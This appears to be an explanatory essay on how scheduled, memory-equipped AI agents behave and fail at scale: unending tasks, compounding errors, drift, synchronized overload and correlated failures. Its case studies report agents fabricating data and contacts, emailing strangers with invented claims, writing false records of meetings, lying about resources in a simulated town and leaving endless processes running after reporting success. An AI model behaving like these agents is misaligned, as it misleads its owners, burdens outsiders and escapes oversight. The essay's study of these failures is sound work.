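# What Can Go Wrong When Many AI Agents Act on Their Own Schedules

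## How an AI agent comes to act without being asked

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools and memory that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. The model by itself only takes in and produces text. Tools turn that text into actions, so an agent with the right tools can send email, run commands on a computer, change files, make payments or place orders with a web service. An agent's owner is the person or organisation that sets it up and can change or withdraw its permissions. The provider is the company that supplies the model, and one provider's model may be used in the agents of many owners who don't know of one another.

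Chatbots in the early 2020s did nothing until somebody typed a message. Agents can now start work when a timer runs out or an email arrives, and can continue for days or weeks without anyone approving each step. As they work, they affect one another. One agent's email arrives in an inbox that another agent handles, and one agent's purchase moves a price on which others base their own purchases. These interactions can cause harm even when every agent has done more or less what its owner asked, and someone who had read any one agent's instructions would often not have predicted the harm.

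### One round of work

An agent works in rounds. OpenClaw, a program that people install on their own computers to run agents, is a useful example because its manual explains in detail how it works. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* lists the stages of a round as intake, context assembly, model inference, tool execution, streaming and persistence.

Suppose an agent handles invoices for a small company, and a timer starts each round of its work. The program running the agent assembles a text for the model from the owner's standing instructions, notes from earlier rounds and the message that came with the timer. The model responds with a request to use a tool, in this case to search the inbox for unread mail from suppliers. The program runs the search and adds the result to the text. From this longer text, the model produces its next request, perhaps to open an attachment and compare it with an order.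 This cycle can repeat many times. When the model produces a final reply instead of another request, the program delivers the reply, if there is a recipient, and saves a record. The agent may also have written a note during the round for later use.

The owner wrote the instructions and supplied the tools, but the model chose each action based on what the previous one returned. The same instructions can therefore lead to quite different actions when the inbox contains different messages. Other people and other agents wrote much of what is in that inbox.

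### What starts a round

A trigger is whatever starts a new round: a person's message, a timer, an event, or another agent's message. Only a person's message requires someone to be present.

The simplest timer is the heartbeat, a regular wake-up at which an agent looks for something to do. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* describes the design that OpenClaw used until the second half of 2026, in which the heartbeat came every 30 minutes by default, or every hour with some kinds of Anthropic login. Each time, the program sent the model a fixed prompt to read a checklist file, HEARTBEAT.md, follow it strictly, leave old tasks from earlier chats alone, and answer with a set code word if nothing needed attention. The program discarded that answer, so the owner didn't see it. The manual's sample checklist has three instructions, which are to scan the inboxes for anything urgent, check in with the owner during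 the day if nothing else is pending, and, if a task is blocked, write down what is missing and ask next time. If the file existed but was blank, the program skipped the heartbeat. If there was no file, the heartbeat ran anyway and the model decided what to do.

OpenClaw has since replaced the separate heartbeat with an ordinary scheduled job. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, setting up the program now creates this job, called "Proactive check", which also runs every 30 minutes unless the provider supplies a different interval. The checklist has moved from HEARTBEAT.md to a private note attached to the job. The agent can edit this note while the job is running, and so change what it will look for at the next wake-up.

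Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* describes a similar timer for the Hermes agent. In its example, the agent checks every 15 minutes whether a software test has finished. The prompt includes an instruction to reply briefly and stop when nothing meaningful has changed, so that an idle heartbeat doesn't generate busywork. Presumably the developers thought a model woken with nothing to do might well invent work.

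A scheduled job, also called a cron job after an old Unix utility, is a task set to run at a fixed time or interval, such as a report at nine every morning. The scheduler runs outside the model. OpenClaw's *How automations work* explains that the program stores jobs in a database so they survive a restart, and runs up to eight at once, or up to sixteen if the computer has spare memory. A job that starts with a fresh session has 60 minutes to finish unless the owner sets another limit. According to the same page, when a person has asked for much the same thing several times, the agent offers to turn it into a job. It restates the timing and the task in plain words and, if the person agrees, creates the job and runs it once as a test. That approval covers every later run until someone removes the job.

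Events are the remaining kind of impersonal trigger. OpenClaw's *Automation* lists among them a new email and a webhook, a message that one web service automatically sends another when something happens. The owner sets the time of a scheduled job, but an outsider may determine when an event starts the agent and what the agent reads first. OpenClaw's email trigger therefore checks the sender and handles the message in a separate session.

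Another agent can send an email or chat message through the same channels a person uses, and the receiving program may have no way to tell the difference. Agents also start other agents on purpose. OpenClaw, for example, lets an agent hand part of a task to a "subagent" and wait for the result. In both cases, one agent's output can start another agent's round with no person sending or receiving it.

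### How memory joins the rounds together

A language model keeps nothing from one session to the next. OpenClaw's *Memory overview* states that "The model only remembers what gets saved to disk". An agent's continuity comes from persistent memory, meaning files or records that it writes in one session and reads in later ones. In OpenClaw these are mostly plain text files. One holds long-term facts and decisions, and the program loads it at the start of each session. Others hold daily notes, and a scheduled background process moves the useful parts into the long-term file.

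Suppose the invoice agent notes on Monday that a supplier has promised a corrected bill by Thursday. On Thursday a timer starts a round, and the agent reads the note, finds no bill and sends a reminder. The owner asked for nothing that day and may have forgotten the matter. Each round lasts perhaps a minute, but the note links them into one task that runs from Monday to Thursday. If the timer runs every 30 minutes, the agent has nearly 150 chances to act on the task in that time. Whether the task ends depends on a stopping condition, a rule for when the agent should treat a task as finished or give it up. Timers and memory files don't automatically include one.

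*OpenClaw AI Agents*, from Bau Lab, whose agents also appear in the Agents of Chaos study, describes agents that keep daily journals, long-term notes and lists of hard rules to make up for what the model forgets. When their email connection crashed, the agents logged in again and changed their own settings at three in the morning, without being asked. The lab presents this as a success, and by its account nothing went wrong. The episode shows that agents equipped this way can repair the systems they depend on when nobody is awake to consult.

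An agent's memory can preserve permissions as well as facts. OpenClaw's "standing orders" give an agent permanent authority over a defined area of work, and the program inserts them into every session. An agent may also note for itself that its owner approved something. OpenClaw advises recording who gave such an approval and when it expires, and warns that memory "does not enforce policy". If a note reads "payments to this supplier are fine", with no date or limit, the agent could take it as permission months later.

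### What supervision can mean

People use "human oversight" for at least three practices. A person can approve each action before the agent takes it, watch the agent work and interrupt it, or review the record afterwards.

By default, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, requests approval before acting. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these requests, and users can let an automatic checker handle approvals instead. Approval is harder to get when an agent runs on a schedule, because the user may not be there. OpenClaw's *Automation payloads* sets out an "unattended run contract" for scheduled jobs that start with a fresh session. Under this contract, no one is present to clarify or approve, and the final reply must be the finished work, not a plan or question, unless the job's instructions call for one. The model therefore has to resolve ambiguities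 that it would have asked about in conversation. If a command requires approval, the run waits for the owner's decision. The owner can choose "Always allow", which lets later runs of that job proceed without asking.

It is hard for an owner to watch an agent whose timer fires day and night. The owner can review the runs afterwards, since OpenClaw keeps a history of them, but a check that finds nothing to report can finish without sending a message, so the owner has to look in the history to find it. Even then, there are limits to what human checking can catch.

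Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) measured how long Claude Code worked in interactive sessions before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median stretch was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one stretch in a thousand exceeded, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic saw no sharp jumps when new models came out, and infers that people were giving the models less autonomy than they could already handle.

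The study also tracked what users do as they gain experience.

| Practice in Claude Code | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with every action approved automatically | about 20% (under 50 sessions) | over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Stretches of work that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | around 9% |

Anthropic interprets the two rows together as a shift from approving actions to watching them, which seems fair for users who are sitting at the screen. The first row may partly reflect users simply changing a default they found tiresome, as the company acknowledges. A higher rate of interruption also doesn't show how many bad actions users missed.

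A second part of the study examined 998,481 individual tool calls from Anthropic's customers, which Claude classified. About 73% appeared to have some human involvement, and 0.8%, or about 8,000 calls, appeared irreversible. Human involvement was less common in complex work (67%) than in simple edits (87%). Automated system health checks during heartbeats were among the most autonomous groups, scoring 8.0 out of 10 for autonomy but only 1.1 for risk. These averages are reassuring, but their main limitation is that Anthropic could not link the calls into sequences. A harmless health check counts as low-risk whether or not it began a longer series of actions, and the data do not show how one customer's agent affected another's.

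A later Anthropic analysis of about 400,000 interactive sessions between October 2025 and April 2026 put the average time people spend using Claude Code at 20 hours a week. Neither study reports how long agents run when a timer starts them and nobody is in the session.

### One agent, a team, and strangers

Everything so far applies to an agent working alone, with one owner who wrote all its instructions and can stop everything it does. Its mistakes can be serious, but the owner has only one agent to check for the cause.

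Many owners now run teams of agents. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, the software engineer Addy Osmani describes a progression from one agent, to several working in isolation, to an orchestrating agent that turns a backlog or a schedule into continuous work. In this last stage, which he calls "management by exception", a person steps in only when something fails. The owner of a team can still read every agent's instructions and withdraw every agent's permissions, but probably can't follow all the messages that pass between the agents.

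Owners have less control when their agents meet other owners' agents in a shared service, such as a marketplace, a code repository or email. An owner can't see the other agents' instructions or switch those agents off, and may not realise that they are agents at all. Because nobody designed the combined system, the agents can interact in ways that no owner has tested, even if each owner was careful and tested their own agent well.

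### A classification of what can go wrong

The most widely used classification of these problems comes from *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation. It distinguishes three failure modes by the agents' goals and what the people who deployed them wanted. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents with the same goal, while conflict is a failure to cooperate among agents with different goals. Collusion is cooperation where people wanted competition, as when selling agents in a market keep prices up together.

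Alongside these they list seven risk factors, conditions that can bring about any of the three failures largely regardless of the agents' incentives:

- Information asymmetries: an agent has information that others lack, and the gap leads to miscoordination, deception or conflict.
- Network effects: a minor change in some agents, or in which agents are connected, can dramatically alter the behaviour of the whole group.
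- Selection pressures: training, and the choices of those who deploy and use agents, can favour undesirable behaviour.
- Destabilising dynamics: agents that adapt to one another can create feedback loops, in which an agent's output changes what others do and their actions come back to it as input.
- Commitment and trust: agents that cannot make believable promises, or tell whose promises to believe, miss arrangements that would have benefited both sides.
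- Emergent agency: a collection of harmless agents can show goals or capabilities that no member has.
- Multi-agent security: connections between agents open routes of attack that a single agent does not have.

Hammond and colleagues say that the factors overlap and may be incomplete. They wrote when groups of advanced agents were still rare, and they drew on past events, earlier research and some experiments of their own. Even so, *The AI risk repository* (2024), a catalogue of published AI risks, uses their three modes and seven factors in its multi-agent category. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a review of safety tests, also cites the seven factors, and asserts that tests of single agents cannot predict collusion, cascading failures or leaks of information between agents. Hammond and colleagues claim only that work on single agents will not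 necessarily deal with such risks. Their claim is easier to defend, because a test of one agent can at least reveal that it obeys instructions from strangers, which is informative about what a thousand copies would do.

The seven factors do not include timers or memory, which let agents interact repeatedly, at any hour, and based on notes that no person has reread. According to a footnote in the report, the three failure modes also leave out cases in which the agents' objectives hardly matter and the problem is their incompetence or vulnerability. For example, if several hundred invoice agents all retry a broken payment service on the hour and keep it from recovering, their goals do not conflict and they have not colluded. This could be called miscoordination, but the agents never had a common task to coordinate on.

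## Tasks that do not end and behaviour that drifts

A single agent can cause trouble if it has no stopping condition, or if its behaviour changes over weeks of running while its instructions stay the same. Agents in a large group can have these faults too, but they can also cause trouble because of their number, as when several hundred retry the same payment.

### Work without a stopping condition

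Suppose an agent's heartbeat wakes it every 30 minutes, or 48 times a day. Its inbox holds 20 emails from 20 people, and its owner has told it to answer the emails in the inbox. At the first wake-up it sends 20 replies, as the owner wanted. The instruction doesn't exclude emails the agent has already answered, so the agent is still following it correctly when it sends 20 more replies half an hour later and at every wake-up after that. After a day it has sent 48 × 20 = 960 replies, 48 to each person.

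In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues describe a fault of this kind in a live test. In February 2026 they set up six OpenClaw agents, each on its own virtual machine that ran day and night, with email, persistent memory and access to Discord, a chat service. Four of the agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents and were encouraged to try to break things. The study was designed to find out which failures could happen, and did not measure how often they would happen in ordinary use.

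One early instruction to the agent was to check email and respond when appropriate. It kept answering messages it had already answered, because nobody had specified when an email counted as dealt with. Shapira and colleagues first told it to work out its own way of keeping track, and eventually restricted it to unread messages. This apparently simple instruction took several days to get right.

The unread rule would cut the 960 replies in the example to 20. It wouldn't help if one of the correspondents were another agent under the same rule, because every reply arrives as a new unread message. Two such agents, each waking 48 times a day, could together send up to 96 messages a day for as long as both kept running. To prevent that, the owner would need a different rule, such as a limit on replies per conversation.

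It also matters whether the program enforces the rule. During a long dispute about privacy, an agent called Ash announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but it still replied whenever someone new addressed it. Each new message triggered Ash, and it had no way to mute the channel. A limit enforced by the program would have held, but Ash's announcements only added text to the conversation.

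### Loops that researchers set off on purpose

The study's looping experiment began with a false alarm. The person who owned Ash and a second agent, Flux, saw them replying to each other repeatedly, panicked and took Flux down. In fact, a person had been prompting them every few messages. Shapira and colleagues thought the idea deserved a proper test, so they had someone who owned neither agent try to start a real loop.

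This tester first asked Ash to watch its files until they stopped changing. Ash checked for about three minutes, found no further changes and sensibly finished. Next, the tester asked Ash to write the time of each check into a file and to watch that same file for signs that it was out of date, so every check would change the file being checked. Ash handed the job to two background scripts, neither of which had a condition for ending, and announced that setup was complete. When the tester asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly listed the problems, including that the processes would be hard to kill later, but it left the two scripts running and offered to build a larger version.

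An owner could easily miss scripts like these, because the round that created them is over and the agent has reported success. The scripts now run without the model, so switching off the agent's heartbeat would not stop them.

Flux got into a loop with itself when it came across its own earlier posts on Discord, mistook them for posts by a second copy of itself, and began publishing its source code so that the two could compare. Ash posted an accurate diagnosis but didn't intervene, and Flux sorted out the confusion after about six minutes.

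Finally, the tester told Ash and Flux to relay messages. Whenever one posted, the other was to respond with its thoughts and a follow-up question. Because every reply had to include a question, neither agent could end the conversation while following the instruction. The agents then designed a coordination protocol that nobody had requested, and Flux created a scheduled job to check for Ash's messages indefinitely.

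The study's paper and web page differ on how long the relay lasted. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), as posted in February, reports that the relay ran for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write text. It also reports that the owner intervened. The project's web page, which links to logs of the case, reports that the relay lasted about an hour on 8 February, after which the agents switched off their own relay jobs.

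The conversation seems more likely to have lasted one hour than nine days. Sixty thousand tokens over nine days is fewer than 300 an hour, which is very little for two agents that answer each other promptly, while over one hour it is 1,000 a minute, an ordinary rate for a chat. Scheduled jobs were failing often at the time, though, so a slow relay is possible. The duration affects what to conclude about the agents, because if the conversation lasted an hour, they ended it even though their instructions gave them no reason to.

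Shapira and colleagues were surprised by how rarely the agents acted unprompted. An agent could have put its own to-do list into its heartbeat checklist and worked through it overnight, but the agents usually asked people for detailed instructions, even when their owner had told them to act autonomously. Faulty scheduling may explain some of this, but even after an upgrade on 10 February fixed the errors, the agents rarely created scheduled jobs unless their owner told them to. The endless processes in this study therefore came from open-ended requests and hardly at all from the agents' own initiative.

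An obvious objection to the experiment is that Shapira and colleagues deliberately ignored OpenClaw's security guidance, which warns that its agents are not meant for use by several people and that untrusted people should not have direct access to channels such as Discord. They also removed the usual restrictions on tools, and they call the result a "homebrewed" system. The objection greatly weakens the evidence from the relay and the monitoring scripts, because a stranger to the agents' owner started both. It matters less for the repeated emails, because any owner might give the instruction that caused them. An agent with a public email address will also receive requests from strangers regardless of the guidance. Another tester emailed two agents to ask them to remember all their conversations with her. Each agent created a file that grew with every exchange, and the mail server stopped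 working after about ten emails with attachments of roughly 10 megabytes each.

### How small errors add up

An agent with a good stopping condition can still go wrong if the task takes many steps. The usual way to estimate this risk is to multiply probabilities. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, it gets all *n* steps of a task right with probability *p* to the power *n*. An agent that gets 99.9% of steps right will finish a 1,000-step task without a mistake in only about 37% of attempts. To have a 90% chance of doing so, it could make only one mistake in about 9,500 steps on average. An agent that wakes 48 times a day and takes 20 steps each time takes nearly 1,000 steps a day.

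This arithmetic is useful, but it depends on two assumptions that often fail. One is that every error is permanent. Agents can notice a failed command and try again, and people correct them too. If the agent in the example catches nine of every ten mistakes before they do damage, only one step in 10,000 goes permanently wrong, and the chance of finishing cleanly rises from 37% to about 90%.

The other assumption is that errors are independent, meaning that a mistake at one step doesn't make a mistake at the next more likely. Suppose instead that the agent still averages one error per 1,000 steps, but makes 100 errors in one task out of every hundred and none in the rest. It would then finish 99% of tasks without a mistake and fail badly at the other 1%. An owner who measured only the average error rate could not tell this agent from the one that succeeds 37% of the time.

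Persistent memory links errors in this way. If an agent writes down something false, it will read the note at every later wake-up, and each decision based on it will be wrong for the same reason. Tekofsky, in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, gives an example from a long-running public experiment with AI agents. When OpenAI's o3 couldn't find real data, it habitually made up plausible placeholders and later treated them as genuine. It once invented a contact list of 93 people, and the other agents believed the list existed and wasted more than eight hours on it.

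### Five simulated towns

Drift is a gradual change in an agent's behaviour over a long run while its instructions stay the same. The formula for compounding error doesn't describe it well, because a drifting agent may carry out each step competently while its interpretation of the task changes.

Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence World*, tried to study drift in a simulated town with more than 40 locations. Ten agents lived there for up to 15 days. They kept diaries and records of their relationships, had to earn energy to stay alive, and could pass new rules if 70% voted in favour. The original rules prohibited theft, violence, arson and deception, although the agents' 120 or so tools included ones for punching, stealing and setting fire to buildings. The researchers ran five versions of the town. In four of them all ten agents used the same model, and in the fifth the agents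 used a mixture of the four. Emergence AI's *Emergence World*, an account by the company that ran the study, gives these crime counts:

| Model in the town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (all dead after about 4 days) | 183 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 (all dead within 7 days) | 2 |
| Mixture of all four | 3 | 352 |

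The figure for the mixed town is uncertain, because the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237. The zero for Claude covers only punches, thefts and arson, which agents commit with dedicated tools. Akkil and colleagues also compared the agents' statements with the record of how many credits each held. In the Claude town, they confirmed 18 cases in which an agent asked others for credits while falsely claiming to have none, more than in any other town. The GPT-5-mini agents committed almost no crimes, but they failed to do what was necessary to survive.

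The evidence for drift is weaker than the company suggests. According to the paper, the total number of crimes in the Gemini town rose in a nearly straight line. The agents were therefore breaking the rules about as often in the second week as in the first, which looks more like a steady disposition than a change. In the mixed town, the total rose steeply and then levelled off. Akkil and colleagues wonder whether the agents had developed some restraint, but by the company's account seven of the ten had died by then, which would have reduced crime anyway.

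Emergence AI also reports that Claude agents, which were peaceful among themselves, took up theft and intimidation in the mixed town, and suggests that they learned this from their neighbours. The evidence for this is thin. By the paper's count, which leaves out intimidation, Claude agents there committed three crimes in 8,168 actions, all by the same agent. Grok agents changed much more, from crimes in 4.6% of their actions in their own town to 0.4% in the mixed one, so if neighbours do affect a model's behaviour, they can evidently improve it too.

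Akkil and colleagues ran each version of the town "several times", but don't say how many, and report one run of each that they consider representative. Repeated runs showed the same general pattern but different figures, and they make no statistical or causal claims about the models. Readers therefore can't tell whether 683 crimes is typical of Gemini 3 Flash or the high end of a wide range. The models were the cheaper versions from each provider, and newer ones have since overtaken them.

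The study was done by researchers at Emergence AI, which Angelo (2026), in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, describes as an enterprise AI startup. The company ends its account by arguing that future AI systems must have "formally verified safety architectures", meaning software limits that engineers have mathematically proved to work. A firm that builds AI systems for businesses has an interest in that conclusion. The conclusion may still be right, but the researchers didn't compare towns with and without such limits.

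### Months of real operation

A model in a simulated town with a tool for arson may treat it all as a game. The best-documented cases of behaviour over weeks in less artificial surroundings are a shop and a group of agents with internet access.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how Claudius, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, managed a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. It chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on Slack. It kept notes because the shop's full history was too long for the model to process at once. When an employee questioned the point of a 25% staff discount in a shop where nearly every customer was staff, Claudius agreed and announced that it would eliminate discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Anthropic suspects that the model's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant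 customers' requests, in which case each new request for a discount could lead it to reverse its earlier decision.

On 31 March Claudius also reported a conversation with a nonexistent employee of Andon Labs, the firm that restocked the shop. Overnight it claimed to have visited the Simpsons' home address in person to sign a contract, and the next morning it promised to deliver products wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff objected that a language model can't wear clothes, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It then noticed that the date was 1 April. It wrote in its notes that security had met with it and explained the episode as an April Fool's joke, though no such meeting took place, and it went back to running the shop afterwards. Anthropic doesn't know what caused the episode or why it ended. The false record of the meeting seems to have cancelled out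 the earlier false records, and no formula for compounding error would predict that kind of recovery.

For a second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the company used newer models and gave Claudius a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic points out that both agents ran on the same underlying model, so the manager shared many weaknesses with the agent it was supposed to control.

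The two agents also talked to each other at night, and staff sometimes came in to find that a conversation about sales had continued until morning and turned into exchanges about "eternal transcendence". In one exchange, the agents said it had lasted 12 hours and 47 minutes. In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, Anthropic's Sam Bowman describes the same pattern in conversations between two copies of Claude. The models reach a natural stopping point, start expressing gratitude for the conversation and, if nothing ends it, move into a state of bliss. His tentative explanation is that training teaches models to make a conversation slightly warmer and more open-hearted, and that fifty such steps in a row produce mantras and spiral emojis.

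Each of those steps is small and would look harmless to a reader. They add up because all go in the same direction and neither agent brings in anything from outside that would change the subject. Nautilus' *Why Are These AI Chatbots Blissing Out?* quotes Anthropic's finding that between 90% and 100% of conversations between two copies of Claude quickly turned to consciousness or the models' own existence. The overnight talks were therefore less unusual than they sound. A person saying goodnight, or a limit on the number of messages, would probably have prevented them.

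Anthropic eventually stopped the rambling with firmer prompts. It also made Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared. So behaviour over a long run can get better as well as worse, but people kept changing the instructions, the tools and the model here, so the shop's results don't show what would have happened if they had left the agents alone.

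Sage, a US nonprofit, has run AI agents for longer. Its AI Village, the experiment in which o3 invented the contact list, began in April 2025 with four agents working two hours each weekday. Each agent has its own computer, internet access and a Google account, and they all share a group chat. Sage gives them a new open-ended goal every one to four weeks. By December it had assigned 16 goals and tried 19 models.

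Some of those goals led the agents to contact people outside the experiment. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes how four Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists within two weeks. According to Tekofsky, only dozens got through because the rest went to addresses that did not exist. Most of the emails contained invented claims, such as partnerships with charities. Nobody had told the agents to lie or to write to so many people, and Sage found out afterwards.

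At Christmas 2025, the goal for the agents in the Village was to do random acts of kindness. The goal clearly lacked a stopping condition, since no number of kind acts would complete it. According to Sage's summary, quoted in It's FOSS's *Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious Over This Appreciation Email*, the agents took the goal to mean sending hundreds of unsolicited emails to famous programmers. One went to Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go, who was furious. The software developer Simon Willison traced the email to the Village. Two other well-known programmers, Guido van Rossum and Dan Abramov, also complained. A single thank-you note does little harm, but the agents lost almost nothing by sending more, and the burden fell on the recipients. Sage now instructs its agents not to send unsolicited messages to humans.

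Tekofsky reports that the agents of early 2025 often got stuck or distracted within minutes or hours, while the newer models at the end of the year stayed on task longer and made fewer things up. She adds that the agents often became less effective once they had done the most obvious tasks. Later records of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model that Sage has kept running, show what an agent may do with the remaining time. AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, a November 2026 profile that another model wrote and that may contain mistakes, credits it with more than 4,400 poems and several serial novels. One novel had reached roughly chapter 377 when a Claude agent declared it complete. When something blocked its work, Gemini posted hundreds of nearly identical messages saying it would wait. In one, it wrote that it was in a loop and could get out only by acting, then wrote that it would wait.

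The same agent, Gemini, provides the best record of drift through memory. In 2025 it kept misclicking and recorded the failures in its memory as system faults, so it came to treat each new misclick as another fault. Tekofsky asks whether a fresh copy of the model would have developed the same habit, but Sage can't tell because it runs only one copy of each model, with one continuous memory. By June 2026 Gemini had spent weeks recording attacks by a "hostile adversary" that it claimed was sabotaging its computer, and had written a manifesto about them.

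Sage asked the other agents to help. AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026), a machine-written summary of the day, records that they got Gemini to try a simple download and a simulated software installation before touching its firewall. Both worked, and Gemini formally withdrew its theory. AI Village's *Saving Gemini* reports that this took nine minutes. Gemini could have run these tests at any time, but for weeks it had not.

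The correction was still in Gemini's memory a week later. The agent went back to working on the goals Sage set, though it was no better at them, and it now blamed its misclicks on bugs instead of an enemy. According to the November profile, the retraction did not last long.

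## Many agents making the same choice at the same time

Gemini's misreading of its own misclicks affected one agent. A fault that small can do serious damage when thousands of agents have it at once. The agents may all act in the same second and overload a service they share. They may also all make the same mistake, causing more failures at once than anyone can handle.

### Waking together

Suppose 10,000 agents wake every 30 minutes, and each makes five requests to a web service that can handle 1,000 requests a second. If the wake-ups are spread evenly, the service receives about 28 requests a second and is nearly idle. If every agent wakes in the same second, all 50,000 requests arrive at once, and the service would need 50 seconds to clear the queue. Many requests would time out before then.

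Agents with unconnected owners can easily start at the same time, because people tend to schedule things at round-numbered times. Davidovič's *Distributed Periodic Scheduling with Cron* reports that teams at Google usually set daily jobs for midnight, and that one such job could start thousands of processes. Google changed its scheduler so that users could type a question mark in place of the hour or minute. The scheduler then chose that value using a hash, a calculation that turns a job's description into an arbitrary but repeatable number. The load was still very uneven, often because jobs had to run at a particular time.

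GitHub's *Fuzzy Schedule Time Syntax Specification*, a draft standard for scheduling AI agents on the code-hosting service, uses the same method. If 10,000 owners write "daily", the rules schedule about 48 agents in each of the busiest minutes, instead of all 10,000 at midnight. But the rules don't scatter intervals given in minutes, so an agent told to run every 30 minutes, also OpenClaw's usual default, starts on the hour and the half-hour with every other agent on that interval.

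Timers that start at different times can also become synchronised. In 1988 Floyd and Jacobson noticed this in routers, the machines that direct traffic between networks. Each router on their laboratory's network sent the others an update every 120 seconds, and within hours of a restart, all the updates were going out together. *The Synchronization of Periodic Routing Messages* (Floyd and Jacobson, 1994) explains that a router restarted its timer only after it had processed its own update and any that had just come in. If two routers sent updates at nearly the same time, each had to process both, so they restarted their timers together. The pair then took slightly longer over each cycle than a router on its own, so their updates drifted later until they coincided with a third router's. In the paper's simulations, adding one router could change a network from almost never synchronised to almost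 always synchronised.

Agents could drift into step as these routers did if their timers restart at the end of each round and their rounds take longer when a shared service is busy. A timer that keeps to a fixed schedule, however long each round takes, avoids this drift, but Floyd and Jacobson point out that it also never separates machines that started together. They recommend choosing each interval at random from between half and one and a half times the normal length. An agent with a 30-minute heartbeat would then wait between 15 and 45 minutes, which few owners would notice.

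Scheduled jobs still cause trouble of this kind. GitHub's *Run start delays in Actions* (2026) reports that on 20 January a shift in the pattern of scheduled jobs used up a resource that other work also needed. For 70 minutes, jobs that people had started by hand began late, and so did GitHub's coding agent. At the peak, the problem affected about 23% of runs, with an average delay of 11 minutes. Every job eventually finished. GitHub doesn't attribute the shift to AI agents.

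### Retries and quotas

A brief overload can last much longer if every sender whose request failed tries again. If all 50,000 requests fail and each sender tries three more times, the service receives 200,000 requests in total.

The standard remedy is exponential backoff, in which a program waits one second after its first failure, then two, then four, and so on. With backoff alone, programs that failed together wait the same length of time and retry together, as AWS's *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls* (2022) describes in its guidance for Amazon's cloud customers. Engineers therefore add jitter, a random extra delay, to spread out the retries.

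Brooker (2022), in *What is Backoff For?*, warns that this works only for short spikes. Brooker, an engineer at Amazon, had helped make jitter popular with an earlier post that didn't explain its limits. Waiting postpones requests without necessarily reducing their number. If a service has a few clients and each finishes one request before making the next, slowing them down lowers the load. But if a million people each visit a website once a day, delaying the retries of those whose requests failed doesn't reduce the number of people still to come. Lasting overload calls for a limit on retries.

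AI agents seem to fall between Brooker's two cases. Within a round, an agent usually waits for one tool to respond before using the next, so a slow tool slows the agent down. But its timer will start another round in half an hour whether or not the service has recovered, and so will the timers of thousands of other owners' agents.

Services also protect themselves with quotas, which limit how many requests they accept in a given time. GitHub, for example, accepts at most 1,500 trigger events every 10 seconds for each repository. A quota like this stops one runaway agent, but not 10,000 agents that each make five requests in a different repository, because each stays within the limit. To handle that, the service needs a limit on total requests and a rule for which ones to reject.

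Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents overloaded a system even though no owner had set a timer. Researchers asked the agents to manage queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents soon wrote background programs that checked 30 times a second whether their jobs could go through. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs, or about one for every 20,000 requests. Anthropic doesn't say how many jobs would have gone through without the flood, so the figures show how much traffic was wasted but not how much work was lost. Asking more often is a sensible tactic for one agent in a queue, but it failed here because all the agents did it.

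### When errors come together

A correlated failure is a mistake that many agents make together because they share a model, instructions or information. Hammond and colleagues list such failures under network effects. A formula from elementary statistics shows how much difference the correlation makes.

Suppose *n* agents each fail at a task with probability *p*. Count a failure as 1 and a success as 0. The variance of one agent's result, which measures how widely it scatters around its average, is *p*(1 − *p*). If the agents fail independently, the variance of the total is simply *n* times that. If the results of any two agents have correlation *r*, each of the *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs adds a further *rp*(1 − *p*), so that

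variance of the number of failures = *np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*].

With 1,000 agents and a 1% error rate, an average of 10 agents fail per round, however correlated their errors are. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, roughly measures how far a typical round is from that average.

| Correlation between agents (*r*) | Average failures | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3.1 |
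| 0.01 | 10 | 10.4 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 31.6 |
| 1 (all fail or none do) | 10 | 99.5 |

A correlation of 0.01 would be hard to detect between two agents, but among a thousand agents it more than triples the spread because there are so many pairs.

If each failure costs only one refund, an owner with enough money can ignore the correlation, since the long-run cost is the same. The correlation matters when harm grows faster than the number of failures. Staff who can sort out 30 failures a day would practically never fall behind if the agents were independent. With a correlation of 0.1 they would, but the formula isn't enough to work out how far. A correlation of about 0.1 is consistent with very different patterns of failure that have nearly the same average and standard deviation. For example, around 110 agents could fail in one round out of eleven and none in the rest, or about nine could fail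 in nearly every round and all 1,000 once in a thousand rounds.

### Thirty agents and one name

Anthropic's researchers saw agents behave alike in several cases, including the job queue. In another case, 30 agents running on the same model came online at the same time to build a game together. Each could choose any name for its branch, a separate line of work in the shared code, and 18 of them chose "mvp-game-loop".

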